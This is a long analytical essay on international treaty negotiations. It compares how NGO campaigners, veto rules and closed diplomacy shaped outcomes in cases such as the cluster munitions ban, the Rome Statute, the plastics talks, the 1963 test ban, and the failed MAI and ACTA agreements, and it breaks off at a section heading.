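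Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008) compares the Oslo and CCW mandates. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". That November, the CCW parties agreed only to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. Borrie doubts they would have agreed even to this without the Oslo process, since they had resisted negotiating on cluster munitions for more than 25 years. The reluctant states seem to have moved because the willing ones could negotiate elsewhere.

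The Oslo process produced a ban, which 107 governments adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The CCW talks continued until November 2011 and ended without an agreement. By then, states were using the veto to block weak rules instead of strict ones. Dozens of states, many of them parties to the ban, rejected a draft that would have let countries keep their newer cluster munitions.

This is a fairly good comparison, because the weapon and the period are the same. But the Oslo process also gave NGOs a larger role and included many developing countries that were not members of the CCW, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. The Oslo process also used a different drafting method, in which core group states revised a discussion paper based on their own sense of where opinion lay, instead of letting every delegation put brackets around the words it disliked.

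The campaigners' own contribution is easier to see in some clauses. A loose group of states, mostly American allies, wanted exemptions for weapons that they owned or hoped to buy. It included France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Some argued that bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism were acceptable. At a conference in Vienna in December 2007, Norwegian People's Aid, a state defence research institute and a British bomb-disposal expert presented a report on the M85, a bomblet that Israel had used extensively in southern Lebanon the year before. Some versions of the M85 have a self-destruct mechanism. The report used Norwegian test data and surveys in Lebanon to show that the mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable. According to Borrie, this made a strong impression on many delegates.

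The final definition is consistent with their argument. Article 2 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) exempts weapons with explosive bomblets only if they meet all five of its conditions. An electronic self-destruct mechanism is just one of these. Others are that each weapon must contain fewer than ten bomblets, and that each bomblet must weigh more than four kilograms and be able to detect and engage a single target. The NGO must share the credit with the state institute that co-wrote the report and with New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, who chaired the talks on the definition and left space for only one further exemption. The allies also gained something, because the conditions allow advanced weapons with sensors, of the kind several of them wanted to keep.

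The campaigners lost on joint operations. The United States took no part in the negotiations, but it pressed its allies about military bases and about operations alongside forces that still used cluster munitions. This was almost the last issue delegates settled in Dublin. Article 21 allows parties to cooperate militarily with non-parties that might use the weapon, as Sarens explains in *Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. A party must still discourage such use, and may not expressly request it where that party alone controls the choice of weapon. The Cluster Munition Coalition sharply criticised the article. An unwilling state that loses its veto because a core group negotiates without it can therefore still influence the treaty, if some of the group's members depend on that state for their defence.

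The convention goes further than the landmine treaty on help for victims. Each party "shall" provide adequate assistance to victims in areas under its control, whereas the landmine treaty requires this only of states "in a position to do so". Borrie considers survivors' advocacy key to reminding delegates of their humanitarian responsibilities. Many governments also supported victim assistance by the Vienna conference, and it required little of their armed forces, which may be why campaigners did so well on it in both treaties.

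### The nuclear weapons ban

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is close to an extreme case of a treaty negotiated without unwilling states. An NGO coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), pushed hard for negotiations, and the UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, nor did nearly all of the countries that rely on American nuclear protection. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the text by 122 votes to one, with one abstention.

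The vote against came from the Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend. Dutch campaigners had collected signatures for a national ban, and parliament had then pressed the government to take part. So the campaigners helped to bring a reluctant government to the negotiations, but its position on the substance didn't change. It voted no because it considered the treaty incompatible with its NATO obligations.

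The treaty's prohibitions are about as strict as they could be. Parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let others station them on their territory. Negotiators added the ban on threats, which was missing from the chair's first draft. Campaigners also wanted an express ban on financing nuclear weapons production, but they did not get it, even though the nuclear powers were absent from the talks.

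But the treaty is much less ambitious than it looks. Almost all of its potential parties had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does add some duties, such as helping victims of nuclear testing. In the ten-state example, it is as if the five most willing states had agreed on 60 when most of them were already at 55. Campaigners often reply that such a treaty stigmatises the weapon and so affects states outside it later, but the text alone can't confirm this.

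### Major powers in Rome, without a veto

The conference that created the International Criminal Court, held in Rome in June and July 1998, is more informative because reluctant major powers were present throughout. About 160 states and more than 200 NGOs attended, and most of the NGOs worked through the Coalition for the International Criminal Court. Delegates were supposed to aim for general agreement, but the rules allowed a two-thirds vote.

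The most contested question was who could start a case. A 1994 draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, allowed only states and the Security Council to do so. The United States and China, which each have a veto in the Council, opposed letting the prosecutor act alone. NGOs and a large group of "like-minded" governments supported letting the prosecutor do so. Article 15 of the Rome Statute grants the prosecutor that power, but requires a panel of judges to approve an investigation. The prosecutor may act on information from any reliable source, including NGOs.

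On the last night the United States and India proposed amendments, and Norway moved that the conference take no action on them. Both of Norway's motions passed by large majorities. States then adopted the statute by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel acknowledged voting against it. If the conference had required consensus, any one of them could have stopped the text or forced the removal of Article 15, so the independent prosecutor probably would not have survived.

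The campaigners' contribution is less certain. The Security Council had already let the prosecutor of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia open investigations on their own initiative when it set up that court in 1993, so the campaigners did not invent the independent prosecutor. Argentina and Germany proposed the compromise under which judges must approve an investigation. The United Kingdom joined the like-minded group, splitting the permanent members of the Council, after a change of government in London. NGOs did supply lawyers to small delegations. They also tallied and published governments' positions, which helped show that a majority favoured an independent prosecutor. Such information is more useful where delegates can vote, because under consensus the size of the majority doesn't matter.

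The majority still made concessions. The Security Council can suspend an investigation for a year at a time. The court can normally act only if the suspect's own state or the state where the crime took place has accepted its jurisdiction, a narrower reach than most NGOs had asked for. France obtained a clause that let a new party opt out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and then voted for the statute. Negotiators could have outvoted France but made a concession to win its support, so the possibility of a vote did not stop them from accepting weaker terms in exchange for wider participation.

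### Small arms under consensus

After the landmine treaty, NGOs tried to repeat their success with small arms. In May 1999 they launched the International Action Network on Small Arms, modeled on the ICBL. But the United Nations, which the Ottawa process had bypassed, wanted to regain control of arms negotiations, according to Brem and Rutherford. Governments prepared a UN conference instead. At the first preparatory session, they could not agree on the conference's date and place, and they settled the terms of NGO participation only at the last session, in March 2001.

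The conference met in New York that July and worked by consensus. Its Programme of Action is not legally binding. Many governments, especially in Africa, wanted it to restrict arms transfers to non-state groups and to call for controls on private ownership of military-style weapons. The United States refused both, and the drafters took them out. In a closing statement, the conference president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, regretted that the concerns of a single state had prevented agreement on either point, and noted how reluctantly the African states had given way.

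In Oslo four years earlier, African states had also opposed American demands, and had won because they could outvote the United States. The contrast suggests that the decision rule matters a great deal, though the two negotiations dealt with different kinds of weapons. Most governments could give up anti-personnel mines, but none would give up rifles, and a campaign about the misuse of rifles had no demand as simple as a ban. Civil society groups in New York also disagreed with each other. The National Rifle Association, an NGO of American gun owners, lobbied against the restrictions, so more participation would not necessarily have produced a stricter text.

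### Campaigners at the table in Escazú

The negotiations for the 2018 Escazú Agreement gave campaigners deeper access than any of these conferences did. The agreement is a Latin American and Caribbean treaty on access to environmental information, public participation and justice. For *Bucking the Trend*, Stevenson (2024) interviewed 23 participants in the negotiations, from inside and outside government. Anyone who registered could vote for the public's six representatives at the talks. Most of those who registered belonged to the Access Initiative, an NGO network founded by the World Resources Institute, and its candidates won all six seats. The representatives could speak in the order they asked for the floor, like any delegate, but only states could introduce text.

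The region had never adopted a binding environmental treaty, and its earlier agreements on this subject were voluntary. Stevenson initially assumed that the new treaty would be binding in name but soft in content. Instead, most of its articles were precise and demanding, with "shall" in nearly every clause on the three rights. She traces two of the treaty's features to the network and its allies.

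One is Article 9, under which each party "shall guarantee" a safe environment for people who defend human rights in environmental matters. The article was not in the original draft but was proposed by Costa Rica. Costa Rica's chief negotiator, Patricia Madrigal Cordero, who had previously been affiliated with the network, drafted the provisions with civil society and UN experts. A Mexican delegate objected that anyone could call themselves an environmental defender, but the recent murder of the Honduran activist Berta Cáceres made it awkward to oppose the article openly.

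The other is the ban on reservations. In the final days Colombia proposed allowing them, as human rights treaties often do. The network and its allies among governments replied that this was also an environmental treaty, and that recent environmental treaties do not permit reservations. The argument prevailed, in Stevenson's account through persuasion rather than by outvoting or excluding Colombia. This makes the ban a clearer sign of campaigners' influence than most of the evidence from the weapons treaties.

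Campaigners' influence also involved choosing what to give up. They accepted a compliance committee that is "non-judicial and non-punitive" because they feared that pushing for everything at once would weaken the rest.

Even here, the choice of participants helped. Only ten countries signed the 2012 declaration that began the process, and others joined as it went on. Its promoters chose a UN regional commission as host over the Organization of American States, partly because the United States was a prominent member of that organization. Governments also avoided an early fight over legal form by drafting the text as if it would be binding and leaving the formal decision to the end, as a legal expert, Concepción Escobar, had advised.

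Businesses did not oppose the treaty either, mostly because they had not noticed the talks. One official organised a national consultation with breakfast for a hundred people, and two came. Domestic opponents became active after the treaty's adoption, and fewer than half of the eligible countries had ratified it when Stevenson wrote. She sees this as a sign that the strict text led to fewer ratifications. It may also mean that some governments were willing to accept less than their negotiators had believed. The interviewees had helped to make the treaty, so they had some reason to regard it as their own achievement.

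### Plastics, with many observers and a disputed vote

The plastics treaty talks show that negotiations can deadlock even when many outside groups take part. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) counts 183 states and 400 observer organisations at the Geneva session where the talks broke down. The observers included waste pickers, Indigenous peoples and environmental groups, but also fossil fuel and chemical lobbyists.

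In principle, the negotiators could have voted on the treaty. UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for the work of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* (2024) require them to seek consensus but allow a two-thirds vote on substance as a last resort. In Paris in May 2023, several governments, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia, asked to put this rule in brackets, while Moldova called the idea unacceptable (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). Bryce's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that the argument took up two of the session's five days. It ended with a statement that members disagreed about the rule and would recall this disagreement if anyone invoked the rule. Members did vote at the same session to fill the remaining seats on the committee's bureau, so the objection was only to voting on the treaty.

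Nobody has called a vote on the treaty since. The main dispute is over limits on plastic production, which about 100 countries support and oil producers oppose. David Azoulay of the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), an NGO, argues in Bryce's article that the mere possibility of a vote makes governments negotiate in good faith, because none of them wants to lose one. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, another campaign group, worries that outvoted countries would leave.

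A vote might not have delivered production limits anyway. If all 183 states voted, a two-thirds majority would need 122 of them. Abstentions don't count, so 100 votes in favour would be enough if no more than 50 states voted against, which means at least 33 of the other 83 would have to abstain or stay away. Bryce, who thinks the majority should be able to move forward, is also unsure whether voting could have closed the gap. Unlike the landmine campaigners, the supporters of production limits face a large minority of states, not just a few isolated powers.

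Many industry lobbyists also attended. CIEL's *Fossil Fuel and Petrochemical Lobbyists Overrun Plastics Treaty Negotiations INC-5.2* (2025) identified at least 234 fossil fuel and chemical industry lobbyists in Geneva, up from 221 at the previous session in Busan. That was more than the combined delegations of the European Union and its member states, and three times the number of independent scientists, according to Health Policy Watch. Nineteen were in national delegations, including those of Egypt, China and Iran.

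CIEL is itself a campaigner in these talks. The Mail & Guardian explains that its figures are probably too low, because its method relies on delegates disclosing their industry ties. But the figures measure attendance, which is no better evidence of influence for companies than for NGOs. Saudi Arabia would have had reasons to oppose production limits even if no lobbyists had come.

After Geneva the talks became less open. Governments elected a new chair, the Chilean ambassador Julio Cordano, on 7 February 2026. McGlone and Ogembo's *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* describes an invitation-only meeting of 20 countries in Tokyo in March and another in Dakar in May. Renewable Matter reports that heads of delegation then met behind closed doors in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July. Cordano says he wants to strengthen observers' engagement, and one youth network considers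 him more transparent than his predecessors. But Cheikh Sylla, Senegal's delegate, argues that anyone who wants a weak treaty needs to "kill the transparency" first.

The chair's latest paper seems to support Sylla only in part. It offers delegates wording that would exclude plastic production, or just production levels, from the treaty's scope. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, published on 5 December 2026, quotes an environmental campaigner who says it "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". The closed meetings may have encouraged this wording, but they can't fully explain it. In August 2025, when hundreds of observer organisations were in Geneva, the previous chair circulated a draft that also dropped production controls, and most governments rejected it.

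Heads of delegation plan to discuss the new paper in the coming week, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible then, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Some people have suggested that the willing countries negotiate on their own, as the landmine and cluster munition campaigners did. Felix Wertli, Switzerland's lead negotiator, told Bryce there is not enough appetite for leaving the UN system. A treaty among willing countries could still shift markets if the largest consumers of plastic joined it, but it would not bind the main producers, whose output is the subject of the dispute.

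### How much each factor explains

Campaigners were active in all six negotiations, so their presence alone cannot explain why the results differ. The results correspond more closely to whether an unwilling major power could block the text. One could in the small arms conference, which produced a non-binding programme without its two most contested provisions. In practice, one could also block the text in the plastics talks, which have produced no treaty after four years. The other four negotiations all produced binding treaties, and in three of them major powers opposed the result or stayed away.

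The loss of the veto therefore probably explains most of the difference in ambition between the weak and strong results. It decided whether there would be a binding prohibition on cluster munitions at all, and whether the court's prosecutor could act without states' permission. Campaigners' influence is easier to see in particular clauses, such as the narrow exemptions for cluster munitions. The main exception is Escazú, where campaigners helped to start the process as well as shape the text, and no great power obstructed it. We can't express the veto's share as a percentage, because there is no common scale for comparing the strictness of a bomblet definition with a prosecutor's powers.

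A weakness of this ranking is that none of the six cases shows what willing states would have agreed on without campaigners. Campaigners added little if those states would have written much the same treaties anyway, but contributed much more than the clauses suggest if the states would otherwise never have met. ICAN's part in bringing about the nuclear negotiations supports the second possibility.

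The decision rule also depends partly on what states want. Governments insist on consensus where they have most to lose, as Saudi Arabia did in Paris when it refused to move forward until the voting rule was in brackets. Talks that keep the veto may therefore be the ones that would have gone badly under any rule. Comparing the two cluster munition forums partly avoids this problem because both dealt with the same weapon, but the Oslo process avoided the veto by going ahead without several of the largest users and producers.

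## What do closed negotiations between states achieve?

NGOs took part in all the main negotiations described so far. Governments also negotiate without them, and many diplomats think they get better results in private. In a closed negotiation, only states see the working text and attend the drafting sessions. One such negotiation produced the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Two others, on foreign investment and on counterfeit goods, produced texts that failed after the public saw them.

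### Why negotiators want privacy

Negotiators may concede more when voters at home cannot watch the talks. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) models this with game theory. In the model, voters cannot be sure that their negotiator shares their interests. If they can watch the talks, the negotiator can prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve the voters better. In closed talks, voters see only the result, so the negotiator gains less from taking a hard line.

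Suppose a compromise is worth 60 to a country, while holding out gives a 40 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. Holding out is worth 40 on average, so the country should compromise. But if the negotiator also gains a reputation for toughness worth 30, holding out is worth 70 to the negotiator, and the talks will probably fail. Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, where voters are unsure of the negotiator's skill and less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in public. Both arguments depend on the audience admiring toughness. An audience that badly wants an agreement might reward a compromise instead.

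Trial offers are also easier to make in private. A delegate can ask whether the other side would accept something, and drop the idea if the answer is no. Once an offer is public, opponents at home can attack it before anyone knows whether it would have worked. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, mentions that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed once they became public. The example also supports openness, since many people would be glad that this deal failed.

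Privacy also makes it easier to link issues. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Each promise had opponents at home, and each leader could point to what the others had given in return. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately wanted the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant to the end, which would have been hard to do in public. Putnam adds that if each domestic interest group sets the position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly find the resulting package unacceptable.

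Arms control negotiations also involve military secrets. States may have to discuss what they own and what they can detect, and they will not do this in front of a hundred delegations. Closed talks keep these secrets from outsiders, but they do not help a state that wants to hide something from the rival it is negotiating with.

### Two tables

Putnam describes a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with other governments and one with the people at home who must ratify the result, such as legislators, ministries or interest groups. He uses "win-set" to mean the set of agreements that the people at home would approve. A deal is possible only if all the parties' win-sets overlap. Ratifiers can usually only say yes or no, because any change reopens the talks with the other side.

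A small win-set can help a negotiator extract concessions, because the negotiator can truthfully say, "I could never get it accepted at home." It also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government sincerely makes a promise but cannot get it ratified.

This gives a more precise argument for secrecy. Public controversy often draws in groups that would lose little without an agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Publicity can also lead a government to commit itself too early. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 per cent of voters like plan A but prefer no deal to plan B, another 45 per cent think the reverse, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each plan could pass with 55 per cent. A government that committed itself to plan B before the talks would lose a deal on plan A that its own voters would have approved.

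But public involvement may also enlarge the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles. He failed, but the strategy makes sense wherever the public wants an agreement more than the ratifiers do.

### What can go wrong in private

Private interests can still have access to negotiators when NGOs are excluded. Putnam describes a 1974 American trade law that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on trade deals and created an elaborate system of private-sector committees to keep in touch with the negotiators. In the formal model in Malis and Smith (2021), closed negotiations let a leader grant a foreign power concessions in exchange for an official visit that helps the leader politically. Rivals at home see the visit but may not see how much the leader conceded for it.

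Closed negotiations can also hurt states that are not part of them. Evidence from World Trade Organization disputes suggests that private talks make a settlement more likely, but *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that the same privacy lets the two sides strike deals at the expense of other states. In a laboratory experiment, Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, found that competing players used private messages to win favours from whoever held power. The players shared more equally when all messages were public. They were dividing rewards among themselves and had no voters to impress, so the experiment does not test Stasavage's argument about posturing.

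Closed talks also let fewer people check the agreement's text for mistakes, and those who ratify it may see the problems only when it is too late to fix them.

### Ten days in Moscow

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958, and they stopped testing for nearly three years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the negotiations through declassified American documents. The main obstacle was underground testing. Remote instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

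The argument narrowed to a disagreement over a number. The table combines figures from Burr and Montford with figures from The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963).

| Time | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7, with 6 or even 5 possible | 2 or 3 |
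| 15 July 1963 | None, if the ban left out underground tests | None |

The win-sets came close but did not overlap. According to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, the gap had little to do with catching cheats. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), he recalls that most of his colleagues never expected anyone to carry out an inspection, and that the right to inspect was meant to answer domestic opponents who would claim the Russians were cheating. Wiesner thought five inspections would have been a good compromise, but senators had threatened Kennedy with the treaty's defeat. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later said he had not dared to go back to the Politburo.

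Private diplomacy had worsened the dispute over inspections in the test ban talks, because an unpublished trial offer is easy to misunderstand as well as easy to deny. Wittner explains in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that Khrushchev believed Kennedy would accept two to four inspections, and persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed.

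The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which draws on American telegrams. The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing. They stated for the record that they preferred a complete ban, then agreed to work on a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, outer space and water. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the negotiations took 12 days, but 15 to 25 July is at most 11.

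The speed of the talks is weaker evidence for closed negotiation than it seems, because the envoys were mostly writing down a deal whose outline both sides had already accepted. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and that on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called a ban in the three environments feasible. Secret letters between the leaders had helped them agree on the outline, but linking the ban to other issues had not. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact and suggested a freeze on military budgets, and the talks succeeded because he let both drop.

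Secrecy also could not solve the Soviet problem with inspections, because Khrushchev was hiding Soviet weakness from the Americans he was negotiating with. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In 1963 the negotiators could only get around this by leaving the tests that needed inspecting out of the treaty. The Soviet Union did later admit American inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty.

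The treaty was still fairly ambitious. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, many of them above ground. Both stopped testing above ground, but underground testing continued for three more decades. Kennedy had promised the American military a vigorous underground programme, and more money for the weapons laboratories, in return for its support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. They had a large effect on what the treaty achieved, although they were not at the negotiations in Moscow.

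### The movement outside the room

Campaigners were not in Moscow either, but they had spent years making nuclear testing a political problem. Between 1953 and 1958 the three powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests. In 1954 fallout from an American test hit a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew. Concern over fallout then spread around the world. In 1957 a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran newspaper advertisements, signed by 48 prominent people, that called for an immediate halt to testing. Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks the public concern that SANE and similar groups raised was a key factor behind the pause in testing that began in 1958.

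Wiesner recalled women marching around the White House every morning, and Kennedy remarking, "Your ladies are out there again." According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Wiesner later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty, rather than the arms controllers inside the government. But Kennedy had restarted atmospheric tests in April 1962, while the women were protesting outside. Wiesner attributed this to pressure from the military, the laboratories, Congress and the newspapers.

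SANE's co-chair, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor with no official position, even took part in the secret diplomacy. In December 1962 he met Khrushchev for more than three hours, carrying a message from Kennedy. He went back in April 1963, at the request of American officials, and got Khrushchev to accept that the quarrel over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech about peace and wrote a draft that the president's speechwriter used. Wittner treats the speech, which Kennedy gave on 10 June, as the catalyst for the treaty. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, also finds Cousins's role important, though he grants that it was small.

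The governments had other reasons to sign. Both had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China. These motives explain why the two leaders wanted a treaty, but not as well why they were satisfied with one that, as some of Kennedy's advisers recognised, left any country free to develop a bomb through underground tests. The treaty did deal with fallout, which had alarmed the public. Public concern probably made a partial ban worth having, but we can't say how far it decided the treaty's scope, because the inspection problem also led negotiators to leave out underground tests.

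Campaigners helped again with ratification. Cousins organised a citizens' committee to promote the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. Ratification required a two-thirds majority, so the treaty would have failed if 15 of its supporters had switched sides. Wiesner recalls that Kennedy found enormous enthusiasm for the treaty when he toured the country afterwards, and came home thinking he would have fought harder for a complete ban had he known. If this memory is right, Kennedy had underestimated his win-set because he had been listening to senators and generals, who were easier to hear than the public.

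The movement then became much weaker. Kimball and Boese think the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

### An investment agreement that ministers had not read

In 1995 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating a Multilateral Agreement on Investment. It would have limited how governments could restrict or treat foreign investors. The negotiators aimed to finish within two years but missed the deadline. In 1997 someone at the OECD leaked the draft to a Canadian citizens' group, according to Global Policy Forum, an NGO, and campaigners spread it over the internet. Governments paused the talks in spring 1998. European Sources Online reports that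 in October the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that France would not return and proposed starting again at the World Trade Organization. The negotiations were over by December.

Jospin was acting on the findings of Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament, and Jean-Pierre Landau, a finance inspector. Their main objection, according to the English translation of their report posted by Olsen (1998) in *Global Civil Society*, was to the draft's structure. Earlier economic agreements had mostly required states not to discriminate between foreigners and their own nationals. The draft also set absolute standards for the treatment of foreign investors and let them take governments to an international tribunal. It opened every economic sector that a state had not listed as an exception, and a "ratchet" made each step of liberalisation irreversible.

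Lalumière and Landau also found that nobody had put these questions to ministers. The technical groups did all the work, and the yearly communiqués that ministers approved repeated the same generalities without mentioning the ratchet or the investors' right to sue. So the negotiators had kept the public out and lost touch with their own governments. By contrast, Lalumière and Landau found the NGOs "perfectly well informed". The trade unions that the OECD regularly consulted were on the whole less hostile than other groups, which suggests that earlier consultation might have softened some of the opposition.

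Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, denies that there was any concealment, because the decision to open negotiations was entirely public. He had been the OECD's chief economist and favoured the agreement's aims. Campaigners complained that they could not see the draft, which is compatible with his point. Henderson blames the failure on disagreement among the governments as well as on the NGO campaign. The governments had picked too many topics and were not ready to accept binding limits on themselves, so supporters came to expect a watered-down text. *Multilateral agreement on investment* (1999) also finds that there were many internal disagreements and that civil society played an important role.

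The French evidence supports this. Business representatives were struck by how many exemptions the United States wanted, and thought the agreement was only interesting if emerging economies signed it. Most of those countries did not take part in the negotiations. By the time the public campaign grew, few people were keen enough on the agreement to defend it.

### A treaty the European Parliament could only refuse

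The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was meant to strengthen enforcement of trademarks and copyright, including online. The European Union and its member states negotiated it with the United States, Japan and eight other countries. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, so neither the EU nor any member state could join. The European Parliament (2012) described this as the first time it had used its new power to reject a trade agreement. Thousands of people had lobbied members of the Parliament directly, and 2.8 million had signed a petition.

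Many of the members who abstained wanted to wait for the EU's highest court to rule on the agreement. The Parliament could not amend the text (Scoop, *European Parliament Rejects ACTA*, 2012), so members who liked only parts of it could not save just those parts.

Opponents objected to both the process and the content. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, called the agreement fundamentally flawed, and CRIN (2012) reports that critics complained of drafting without transparency. But the trade committee objected on substance, because it thought vague language and disproportionate fines could threaten individual rights, according to JURIST's *EU parliament rejects international anti-piracy agreement* (2012). In *ACTA vote in European Parliament* (2012), the European consumers' organisation, BEUC, attacked making internet providers enforce copyright. In all, five parliamentary committees gave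 negative opinions, according to Jasserand's *Vote against ACTA* (2012).

### Secrecy or content?

The content of ACTA and the investment agreement was a more direct cause of their failure than secrecy. ACTA's text was public by the time of the vote, which should have resolved the opposition if secrecy had been the only complaint. The investment agreement's problems were also in the draft itself, and Lalumière and Landau advised against reviving it even with better social and environmental clauses.

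Secrecy still made the texts harder to fix. Negotiators can correct vague wording fairly easily while they are drafting, but by the time the European Parliament received ACTA, it could only accept or reject it. If ministers had heard the objections in 1996, the OECD negotiators might have dropped the investors' right to sue. It is less clear that they would have reached an agreement, since exposure would not have reconciled the United States and France and might just have ended the talks sooner.

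The comparison with the test ban is also uneven, because campaigners wanted governments to sign an agreement in 1963 but to abandon one in 1998 and 2012. A movement that favours an agreement can help closed talks succeed from outside, while one that opposes it has less reason to wait for the finished text and usually finds out too late to do anything except block it.

### When closed talks work

Closed talks seem to work best with few parties. Three governments could settle the test ban in Moscow, and each could comply by giving orders to its own weapons programme. But having fewer parties also means narrower coverage. France and China had no part in writing the treaty, refused to sign it, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

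Privacy is also more useful when the subject is secret military capabilities and each side will make concessions only if the other does. The Bonn and test ban negotiations both involved this kind of exchange. The investment agreement involved much less of it, because OECD members were already largely open to each other's investors and had little left to trade, and most of the countries whose concessions they wanted were absent. US-China talks on AI would suit secrecy better, at least where they dealt with military systems.

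Both economic agreements also set rules for people outside government, such as internet users, which gave many of them a reason to object. Even when a negotiation has few parties and real secrets to protect, a government has to know what the people who must ratify the agreement will accept. Kennedy bargained with the Joint Chiefs as well as with Khrushchev, and had to leave underground testing out of the ban as a result. The OECD's negotiators, by contrast, never asked their ministers about the ratchet.

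## What do studies of many treaties find?

The cases so far can't isolate what NGOs contributed, so some political scientists have compared many treaties or organisations statistically. They find that where NGOs have more access, environmental agreements tend to be stronger and more countries ratify them. But almost all of this evidence is about the environment, and it is unclear how far access caused the results.

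### Access and ambition

*The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold 2013) comes closest to measuring ambition. It studies environmental regimes from 1946 to 1998. A regime is the set of rules and institutions that states build around a problem such as whaling. The data come from the International Regimes Database, which covers 23 environmental regimes and is based on standard questions answered by two experts on each regime (Nikolic 2014, *In Search of Reasoned Consensus*).

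Böhmelt and Betzold tested whether states made deeper commitments where environmental groups had more access and where more groups took part. They used a variant of ordered probit, a regression for outcomes in ranked categories. Their count of groups gives less weight to those with less access than the others. For example, if three groups have access scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, their shares of the total are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Squaring the shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the sum gives 2.58 "effective" groups instead of 3. Three groups with equal access count as 3 whether each scores 0.5 or 1.5, so the count has to be read together with the level of access.

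Böhmelt and Betzold found that commitments were stronger where groups had more access and where more groups took part. They expected the effect of access to depend on the number of groups, and it did, but not in the way they predicted. The two effects therefore can't simply be added together, and the results don't show that commitments are strongest when as many groups as possible have full access.

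The data and analysis have flaws, several of which Böhmelt and Betzold acknowledge. The data are better at recording how much groups participated than how well they did it. The analysis also assumes that the groups wanted stronger commitments. Experts who remember a regime as a success may also remember its NGOs as active, and checking that two experts agree won't reveal this bias if both have the same impression.

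### Speaking and watching

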